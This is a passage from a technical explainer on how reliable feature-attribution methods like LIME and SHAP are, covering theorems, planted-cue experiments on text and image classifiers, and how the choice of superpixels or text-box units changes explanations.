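Rule-based explanations can make part of this distinction. Anchors, a later method by LIME's designers, searches for the shortest set of words that keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of copies when the other words are allowed to change. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applied both methods to a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and the other two smaller, equal scores. By the formulas above, these would be about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 for each of the others. Anchors returned only "good", as it did for a classifier that ignores "not" and "bad".

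Anchors explanations also depend on thresholds. If a classifier requires both "very" and "good", the explanation of "Food is very very very very good!" includes "very", but adding a fifth "very" removes the word from the explanation. Anchors deletes each occurrence independently with probability one half, so at least one of the four survives in 15/16 of copies, or 93.75%, just below the 95% limit. With five, the figure is about 97%, so "good" alone meets the limit.

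### Patches that resemble their replacement

Covering a patch with something very similar barely changes the image. The model's average output is then nearly the same with or without the patch, so the patch's score is close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

For a linear image model, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds the results, Garreau and Mardaoui derive the exact score at any width:

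$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in patch $j$, $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value in the original, and $\bar\xi_u$ is its value in the replacement. In one test on a handwritten digit, the model had large coefficients in a corner of the image where every pixel was black. The replacement pixels were also black, so the patch scored zero.

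By default, LIME replaces a patch with its average colour. If the model gives every pixel in the patch the same coefficient, the differences cancel and the score is exactly zero, no matter how large the coefficient is. Even with unequal coefficients, the differences tend to be small, because each superpixel has a fairly uniform colour. A classifier that recognises the sea by its blue would therefore get low scores on smooth patches of water, because LIME would replace them with nearly the same blue. The sepia photograph is an extreme case, where grey patches produced a misleading map of a car, but average-colour patches would keep their sepia and the map would be blank.

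A low score on a smooth patch can therefore mean either that the model ignores the patch or that the replacement preserved what the model uses. The obvious check is to try a second replacement.

The formula assumes a linear model, so it may not hold for deep networks, which are not linear. For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui replace the coefficient $\lambda_u$ with the average gradient at pixel $u$ along a straight path between the replacement picture and the original. The formula then becomes a sum of Integrated Gradients, another explanation method. They compared the top five patches from LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images per network, dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was 0.99 for a network with a single layer, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks trained on photographs. Random choice would give about 0.05.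 The linear formula therefore predicts which patches LIME will show fairly well for simple networks, but only partly for large ones.

### What nobody can infer from a score

Consider three models that all give 0.8 for "not bad" and 0.5 for an empty text:

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

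Model A is the original example. In all three models, the Shapley values and the coefficients of the unweighted surrogate are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". But deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output by 0.4 in model A, leaves it unchanged in model B and raises it by 0.2 in model C. A user who knows the scores and the output cannot tell whether deleting "bad" will lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged.

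*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result of this kind. Its theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet, the scores from such a method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

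A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The scores depend on the model's outputs from the baseline to the input, so a flexible model can behave in many ways near the input and still produce the same scores if its outputs elsewhere compensate. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) applies these results to describing a model's local behaviour, identifying spurious features and advising people on how to obtain a different decision.

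LIME is not complete, as the four scores of 1/8 show, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues include it only in their experiments. Models A, B and C show that LIME's surrogate can have the same weakness, at least with equal weights. LIME does have one advantage in this example. Its R squared is 0.36 for A, 1 for B and 0.69 for C, which shows that A and C contain an interaction, though not whether it is positive or negative.

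The theorems establish what can happen when the model could be almost anything. They do not show that scores usually mislead for the networks people actually train, where scores may be much more reliable. This fits the result of Günther and colleagues that scores become informative once the user knows that the model is simple. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models resemble A or C. The theorems also concern one fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate limit on rankings of correlated features when developers retrain the model.

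Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. They show that this direct approach can outperform more complex methods. To learn whether deleting "bad" lowers the output, a user can delete it and run the model once instead of guessing the answer from an average. For a review with 40 distinct words, 40 queries give the effect of each single deletion and another 780 give the effect of every pair, for a total far below LIME's default of 5,000. The answers hold only for the chosen removal method, and the approach requires the user to have a specific question.

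Some complaints about scores concern how well they describe the data rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values and LIME give non-zero scores to variables with no statistical relation to the quantity the model predicts. For example, a model might estimate the weight of flour in a bowl by subtracting the bowl's weight from the total. The bowl's weight has no statistical relation to the flour's weight, but the model's output depends on it. A non-zero score for the bowl's weight is therefore faithful to the model, and it misleads only readers who take it to mean that the two weights are related.

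### Groups and interactions

Merging "not" and "bad" hides their interaction. Another option is to score each word separately and add a third score for the pair. With a constant of 0.5, scores of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.8 for the pair reproduce all four outputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) develops a similar idea for Integrated Gradients, because single-feature scores become hard to interpret when features act jointly.

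An exact formula of this kind exists for any model's outputs on the perturbed copies of one input, but it may need a term for every combination of units. For the seven-unit spam comment, that would be 127 terms, making the explanation as long as the list of outputs it is supposed to summarise.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a function made up of $m$ products of features needs at most $m$ group scores to predict the effects of all insertions and deletions without error. The groups may overlap, but errors remain if there are too few groups or if they don't match the products. The theorem therefore supports grouping only when the right groups have been found, and a superpixel algorithm that groups pixels by colour has no information about the model's products.

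You and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the error when each feature has a single score. Suppose the model multiplies two features, and deleting either one or both lowers the output by 1. To match these drops exactly, the scores $a$ and $b$ would have to satisfy $a=1$, $b=1$ and $a+b=1$, which is impossible, and the three errors add up to at least 1. The researchers calculated this minimum total for products of 2 to 20 features and found that it grew exponentially, which they conjecture continues for more features.

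This exponential growth is less serious than it sounds, because the total error is a sum over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially. On their fitted curve for a single product, each additional feature multiplies the total error by about 1.9 and the number of subsets by 2, so the average error per deletion does not grow. In their insertion test, an explanation that scores every feature zero, and so has no content, can pass almost every time. For a product of any number of features, it gives the wrong prediction only for the complete set.

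Merging units into one player preserves the group's contribution but loses the contributions of its members, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out. The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, keeps both by first dividing the credit among groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. It still gives each member a single number, so it doesn't show interactions within the group.

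A group's score can also be smaller than the score of one of its members. Deleting "not bad" changes the output by 0.3, less than deleting "not" alone, because changes in a probability can cancel. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that this cannot happen when contributions are measured by information, meaning how much the units reduce uncertainty about the output given the rest of the text. Each further unit adds zero or more information. However, this measure has no sign, so it does not show whether "bad" made the text more positive or less.

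#### Two scores per token

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that giving each word a single score suits transformers, the networks behind most current language models, especially badly. A transformer combines tokens through attention, which takes weighted averages with weights that add up to 1. If a text is just one word repeated, all the vectors being averaged are identical, so the output is the same for one "perfect" as for five. An additive formula would add the word's score each time. So no such transformer can match an additive formula on all texts, unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

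The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which have them, on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. The models still gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated.

The theorem does not rule out a good linear surrogate for one input, because it concerns all texts up to a given length. LIME's surrogate only has to match the model on copies of one text with words deleted. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it never compares one "perfect" with five. The theorem does give a reason to expect interactions between tokens, since adding any token changes the weight of the others.

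As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a surrogate with two scores per token. The value $v$ is the token's effect on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. In a film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily overrode it. When up to ten random tokens went missing from a sentence, SLALOM predicted the models' outputs with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method.

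Two scores per word still cannot represent "not bad". SLALOM's output for a pair of words is an average of their values, weighted by their importances, so the probability must lie between 0.1 for "bad" and 0.4 for "not" and cannot reach 0.8. Representing the reversal requires a term for the pair itself. Some methods estimate such terms in language models by assuming that only a few of them matter.

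## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To find out how often scores mislead for models that people actually train, experimenters can explain a model when they already know what its output depends on. This is hard to know, because nobody can simply read it off a trained network.

### Models that people can read

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the 2016 LIME paper. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each model to at most ten words per prediction. Anyone can look up which words such a model uses for a given review. LIME then listed ten words per review, using 15,000 altered copies of each review. On average, the list contained over 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both kinds of review.

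Another method removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. It did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

The 90% figure is recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME found. Recall doesn't fall when LIME also lists words the model didn't use. If a model uses four words and LIME lists those four and six others, recall is 100%.

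A bigger limitation is that these models' inputs recorded which words a review contained, so the explanation used the same units as the model, and deleting a word produced another ordinary input. The test could therefore show only whether the scores summarised the deletions correctly, and could not have detected a mismatch between words and the features that a model computes with. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a random forest on averaged word embeddings, where such a mismatch is possible, but they had no list of the words it used and left it out of this test.

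In another simulation, they added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other during training, but equally common in both at test time. They then trained pairs of random forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points in test accuracy. A simulated user who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations picked the better forest more often with LIME than with one-at-a-time removal. This shows that the explanations carried useful information about weak cues, but it doesn't show that any single explanation was right.

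### Planted words

For neural networks, experimenters usually plant a cue, a feature that they add to the training data to give away the label. They then check whether explanations of the trained model point to it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with two text classifiers, a BERT transformer and an LSTM. Their texts were short film reviews of about 20 tokens (the SST2 dataset), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They built three kinds of cue from invented words that occur nowhere in the original texts:

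- **Single token.** The word "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The experimenters inserted a cue into randomly chosen texts, set the labels to match the cue and added these texts to the original data. They then ran two checks to confirm that the trained classifier used the cue. The classifier had to be right nearly every time on new texts whose labels followed the cue, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. A classifier trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts, and it scored 50%. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so a classifier that was almost always right must have relied on the cue.

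The table shows LIME's results with 3,000 copies of each text and each removed token replaced by an "unknown word" token. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, counting only the first token for a single-token cue and the first two for other cues. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to see the whole cue. A perfect mean rank is 1 for a single-token cue and 2 for the others.

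| Texts and cue | LSTM precision | LSTM mean rank | BERT precision | BERT mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, single token | 1.00 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Short reviews, token in context | 0.84 | 6 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Short reviews, ordered pair | 0.85 | 4 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Long reviews, single token | 1.00 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.66 | 82 | 0.77 | 97 |
| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.80 | 40 | 0.71 | 56 |
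| Comments, single token | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.85 | 8 | 0.59 | 77 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.66 | 33 | 0.78 | 21 |

LIME almost always found a single giveaway word, even in a long review. When the cue had two words, LIME often ranked one at the top and the other far down. For the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, a reader of the LSTM's explanations had to go through 33 tokens on average to see both words, compared with 36 in a random ordering.

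In theory, both words should get the same large score and take the top two places. Too few copies can't be the main cause of the shortfall, because results barely improved between 1,000 and 3,000 copies. It also doesn't seem to happen because the rest of the text supports the same label as the cue, since Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the cue always contradicted the text's original label.

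Perhaps the classifiers never learned to rely on both words. The two checks do not rule this out for the token in context, because the context word is present in every test text, so a classifier that ignored it would still score 100%. To discourage this, the experimenters had also put one of the two words alone into some ordinary training texts without changing the label. Another method, which scores each token by the size of the gradient there, had a mean rank of 2 for BERT in all six two-word settings, so BERT's output on the intact text does seem to depend on both words. It is more likely that BERT stops following the rule on texts with many missing words, which are the texts LIME learns from.

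The gradient method was no general solution. On the LSTM its precision for two-word cues was only about 0.5, and LIME did better.

LIME's precision also depended on its settings. On BERT, using 100 copies instead of 3,000 lowered its precision for the single token in comments from 1.00 to 0.67. Replacing removed words with BERT's mask token instead of the unknown-word token lowered its precision for the token in context in short reviews from 0.88 to 0.62.

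In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in the training data of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Such names are more natural in film reviews than "#0". They put a "bad" actor in some negative reviews and a "good" actor in some positive ones, altering about 0.3% of the reviews. After training, inserting the bad actor's name into positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

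The researchers then explained 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name of the same length and gender. A method that gives every name a high score would fail this comparison. LIME separated the two groups about as well as a method the researchers had built from the model's attention heads, and better than Integrated Gradients. However, LIME's scores for the two groups were closer together relative to their spread, so a user who had to guess the cutoff between suspicious and harmless names would have less room for error.

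### Planted marks in photographs

A planted mark in a photograph proves little if the network can recognise the object without it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ruled this out by randomly reassigning the labels on photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the new label. They then altered every photograph with a positive label by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the hue of a stripe or adding noise to a stripe.

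A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. Its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test photographs is less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and examined explanations of the 70 that scored above 95%.

Since the networks could rely only on the alteration, nearly all of an explanation's total score should fall inside the region where the alteration can occur. None of the five methods, of which only LIME removes patches, achieved this consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, placed on average 69% of its total score in a region covering 40% of the picture, where a random map would place 40%. Only SHAP's scores for the watermark reflected the networks' growing reliance on the alteration during training, with the share inside the region rising fairly steadily with accuracy.

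This measure penalizes LIME in two ways. When a superpixel crosses the edge of the region, part of its score counts as outside. The measure also ignores signs, so small random errors on dozens of irrelevant superpixels add up. But two other problems would remain under a more lenient measure.

One difficulty is that a model can respond to the absence of a feature, as when a network labels a photograph negative because it has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark that is present but has trouble constructing one that is missing. An explanation made by removing parts of the input is therefore unlikely to show that the model responded to an absence.

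The other is the replacement colour. Filling a superpixel from the darkened centre with its own average colour leaves it dark, and filling a blurred one this way makes it even smoother, so the output of a network that relies on darkness or blur may hardly change.

#### Hits that mean nothing

An explanation method that finds the planted mark has not always succeeded either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats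 and dogs.

All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Whether the test photograph had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the kind of training accounted for at most 3%. Someone who examined only the networks that relied on the watermark would have counted all of those maps as successes.

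None of the five methods removes patches. Removal offers some protection against this error, because covering a watermark that a network ignores does not change its output. The maps were partly right about the networks trained without watermarks. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the set where most dogs had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs. But nobody could tell from the maps whether the training data contained a misleading cue. Any test with planted cues needs a comparison like this, and the random names in the GPT-2 experiment provided one.

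### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that a network trained on data with a planted cue may not use all of it. In their example, a network learned to tell two training pictures apart perfectly. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge, and the other had a circle in each place. When the experimenters showed the network each shape separately, it was always right on the edge shapes but no better than chance on the central ones. An explanation that highlighted only the edge shape would therefore have been correct, but it would have scored lower for missing half of the planted cue.

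Zhou and colleagues found a related flaw in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where a network could be accurate using either the background or the animal alone. Their random labels prevent a network from using the animal, but don't show which part of the watermark it uses, which might be a single letter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a dark grey background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its basic component checks whether a whole number $x$ equals a chosen number $N$:

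$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr).$$

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero. The first expression is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if $x$ is exactly $N$. Three of these components, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour:

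$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr).$$

This is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour, and the network chooses the colour with the largest total. Every coloured pixel counts equally for or against the chosen colour, and the background has no effect, so the right explanation is known for every pixel. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, similar in size to a small trained image classifier.

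An explanation method passed the test if its F1 score was at least 0.5. F1 is high only if recall and precision are both high. Precision here is the share of the explanation's total score that falls on pixels that matter. LIME's result depended on which algorithm drew the superpixels. LIME failed with the Felzenszwalb algorithm. With Quickshift, its usual choice, it passed, but would have failed with a threshold of 0.6. With Segment Anything, a large neural network trained to outline objects, it would have passed at either threshold.

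LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If a superpixel covers part of a coloured patch and some of the background, LIME wrongly credits the background too. The network and the pictures stayed the same, so whether LIME passed depended only on the choice of units.

Occlusion, which covers one area at a time, was just as sensitive to the fill colour. It passed when the experimenters filled the area with the background colour (red, green and blue values of 20) but failed when they used pure black, although a person would hardly see the difference.

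A good segmentation algorithm can easily trace flat coloured patches. In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which outlines match what the network uses, so users can't choose the right algorithm in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks and simple fully connected ones. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into a transformer's weights, so the right answer is also known for these transformers. *Tracr* warns that results from compiled models may not apply to real ones, which are more complex and store their features less tidily.

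### Regions confirmed by editing

Newer experiments have extended the idea to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They looked for cases in which they could confirm what the model was using, instead of planting a cue.

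The experiment used X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding, and each model had to say whether the finding was present. A case was kept only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image-editing model painted the finding out of the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the area outside the box. This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, for the overlap between each explanation and the experts' boxes in three collections of X-rays.

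| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| RISE | 30.8 | 16.7 | 26.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 54.8 | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| MedFocus | 67.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |

Occlusion and RISE remove arbitrary areas of the image. Gradient-weighted attention uses the model's internals, and it marked so much of each X-ray that it covered nearly the whole box every time. A doctor would learn very little from such a map, but the method still outperformed Occlusion and RISE in two of the three collections.

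The low scores may be partly due to the experts' boxes, which can be larger than the part of the image that the model responds to. An accurate explanation would then cover only part of the box. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that Occlusion marked lay inside the box, which suggests that it often marked the right place. On VinDr-CXR, only 22% did, and overly large boxes cannot explain why the rest lay outside.

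MedFocus, which Xiong and colleagues developed, also works by removal. It blacks out named body parts, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. It did better than the other ten methods and a further variant on all three collections, which again suggests that the choice of units matters. But its list of body parts comes from ImaGenome, one of the collections that supplied the boxes, and its lead over Occlusion is largest on that collection and less than two points on VinDr-CXR.

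These newer results match the earlier ones. LIME can pick out a single giveaway name in a text, but methods that remove parts of an image do poorly unless the parts happen to suit the model.

### What a failure or a pass can prove

Zhang and colleagues point out that a single model on which a method fails is enough to refute the claim that the method is faithful for all models of that type. By that standard, the buried cue words in BERT and the LSTM already refute the claim that LIME reliably shows what a text classifier depends on, at least with the settings that Bastings and colleagues tried. Passing a test proves much less. LIME's near-perfect record with "#0" is good evidence that it will find other single words that always predict the label and coincide exactly with one unit.

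Many real cues are harder to show by highlighting words. Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of words because highlights show them well, and they doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Real cues can also be unreliable and still matter. In GPT-2, an actor's name that agreed with the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by four percentage points on reviews where it pointed to the wrong label, but the comparison with LIME used names that always agreed.

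Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known cue and check whether their chosen method finds it. For example, a hospital worried about timestamps on its X-rays could plant timestamps and run this check. But once someone suspects the timestamps, they can test the real model directly by running it on the same X-rays with and without them. People most need explanations for cues that nobody has thought of, which developers can't plant in a test.

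## Experiments that change the units

Even without a planted cue to look for, a developer can test an explanation by changing its units. If the model, the input and the scoring method stay the same, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from how the input is divided. The comparison shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of units, which most users leave to the software. It can't establish which units are right, because nobody knows what the model uses.

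### How software draws the patches

Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm for dividing images into patches, gives each pixel five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region of this space, and linked pixels form a patch. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) that the user cannot set the number or size of the patches directly.

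SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) does let the user ask for a number of patches, $k$. In a picture of $N$ pixels, it places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$. For 49 patches in a picture 224 pixels square, the spacing is 32 pixels. SLIC assigns each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance across the picture and $m$ is a setting. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. A large $m$ gives compact, nearly square patches, and a small $m$ lets them follow colour edges.

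Felzenszwalb's algorithm groups pixels so that differences inside a patch are small compared with differences between patches, and its patches vary greatly in size. Watershed algorithms treat edges as ridges in a landscape and flood the valleys between them.

Schallner and colleagues ran LIME with several of these algorithms on a network that detects malaria in photographs of blood cells. They compared the top-ranked patch with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.52 for Quickshift at its default settings, 0.89 for Quickshift after tuning, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for a compact form of Watershed. The same network can therefore appear to rely on the parasite or partly on the area around it, depending on the software's settings. But the researchers had tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, which measures plausibility.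 If the network relied on something else in the cell, the map that best matched the marked area would be the most misleading.

In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) describe how automatic patches go wrong on zebra stripes, partly hidden objects and medical images. Their tool lets users avoid some of these errors by outlining an area themselves, and also lets them change its colour, shape or position. On one photograph of a skin lesion, recolouring the lesion changed the network's prediction from a mole (55%) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). Covering the patch could not have isolated the effect of colour, because it would also have removed shape and texture.

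### Scanned documents

Scanned pages are a hard case for superpixels, because a page consists of lines of text and white space instead of coloured objects. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its outputs on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the classifier often confuses. They kept the classifier and the scoring method fixed and varied the units, which were superpixels from Quickshift or SLIC, boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, cells of a regular grid, or text boxes combined with a grid over the rest of the page.

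In the table below, stability is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs on the same page. It is 1 if every run ranks the units in the same order. Deletion is the classifier's average output as the program blacks out units from the highest score down, so lower is better. Insertion is the average output as the program starts with every unit covered and restores them in the same order, so higher is better.

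| Units | Stability | R squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
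| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes used alone as units did best on insertion and deletion and were far more stable than either kind of superpixel. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that units should match the structure of a document. But the settings also differ in how many units they have, so the table doesn't fully support that conclusion.

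#### Fewer units are steadier

The most stable units were the 16 cells of the plain grid, which cut through text wherever a grid line falls. The last five rows use the same text boxes and differ only in how they divide the rest of the page. In these rows, stability falls steadily from 0.875 to 0.615 as the grid gets finer, ending well below SLIC. Telnoff and colleagues also plot stability against the number of segments for individual pages and find the same decline.

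Ordinary regression theory predicts this. Suppose LIME fits its surrogate to $N$ equally weighted copies, each unit is present in about half of them, and there are far more copies than units. The random error in each score is then about $2s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. With 1,000 copies and $s=0.2$, this is about 0.013, whatever the number of units. A text block with a true score of 0.2 is far above that error. If an algorithm cuts the block into 20 pieces worth 0.01 each, the random error is larger than each piece's score, so the order of the pieces changes from run to run.

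R squared is just as hard to compare between settings. If the fit is measured on the same $N$ copies used for fitting, least squares with $d$ units reaches an R squared of about $d/N$ even when the outputs are pure noise. With 300 units and 1,000 copies, that is 0.3. This may be why R squared rises from 0.244 to 0.285 between the 10×10 and 30×10 grids while stability falls, and perhaps also why Quickshift has a better fit than SLIC. At the other extreme, with very few units, the surrogate has fewer distinct copies to match. The units with the best fit in the table, 0.571, have the worst deletion result and the second-worst insertion result.

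#### The blank part of the page

That setting differs from "text boxes only" by a single unit, which contains everything outside the boxes. Adding it lowered insertion from 0.764 to 0.179, and dividing the same area into a grid raised insertion to 0.522. When only the text boxes are units, the rest of the page is never covered, so the classifier receives a fairly ordinary page with some black bars on it. With superpixels or a grid, about half of the page turns black. Text boxes may therefore have an advantage partly because they black out less of the page, and not only because they divide it in better places.

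Quickshift's results also fit this reading. Its deletion figure of 0.073 is good, but its insertion figure of 0.080 is the worst in the table. A classifier whose confidence collapses when even a few patches are black would produce both numbers, whatever the order of the patches.

#### The identification code

The strongest evidence for text boxes concerns a known flaw in the RVL-CDIP collection, where many pages carry an identification code that gives away their category. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers relied on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions and covering the codes lowered accuracy substantially. Standard LIME explanations had not revealed this reliance.

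They examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC patches as units, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and once it was 71st. An analyst using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut, because people rarely read that far down a list of patches.

The comparison starts from the pages on which text boxes did well and does not count the pages on which SLIC ranked the code first and text boxes did not. Given the earlier experiments with covered codes, the classifier probably used the code on many of the 15 pages. Blacking out only the code on each page would confirm this.

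Telnoff and colleagues attribute the code's low rank to SLIC's coarseness, since a patch larger than the code merges it with the background, but this can't be the whole explanation. A patch that contains the entire code and some blank paper still removes the code when LIME covers it, so its score should remain high unless blackening the paper has an opposite effect. A rank of 71 also means that the page had at least 71 patches, so the segmentation was not very coarse. The code may instead have been split between patches, which would divide its score, as the theory of dilution predicts. With so many patches, noise could also push a small score far down the list. Another possibility is that the classifier stopped responding to the code once half of the page was black.

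Merging units can also hide individual cues, even when the merged unit's score is correct. If a patch contains a code, a signature and part of a table, a high score for the patch doesn't show which of the three mattered.

### Photographs with equal numbers of patches

Separating the effect of the patches' shape from that of their number requires holding the number fixed. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) came close to this in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* by comparing a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 patches. They recombined the parts of explanation methods into more than 300 versions and tested these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took nearly a billion network runs.

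For each map, they covered the photograph in stages, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest. They measured the map's quality as the average output in the first case minus the average in the second, in percentage points. A good map gives a large difference, because covering unimportant pixels first keeps the output high for longer.

They also varied how a map assigns scores to pixels. Usually every pixel in a patch gets the patch's score. In the alternative, taken from RISE, a pixel near a border gets a blend of the surrounding patches' scores. The columns of the table are formulas for turning the networks' outputs into scores. PDA (prediction difference analysis) subtracts the average output without a patch from the original output. In the table, LIME, SHAP and RISE refer only to those methods' formulas.

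| Patches | Scoring | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Per patch | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
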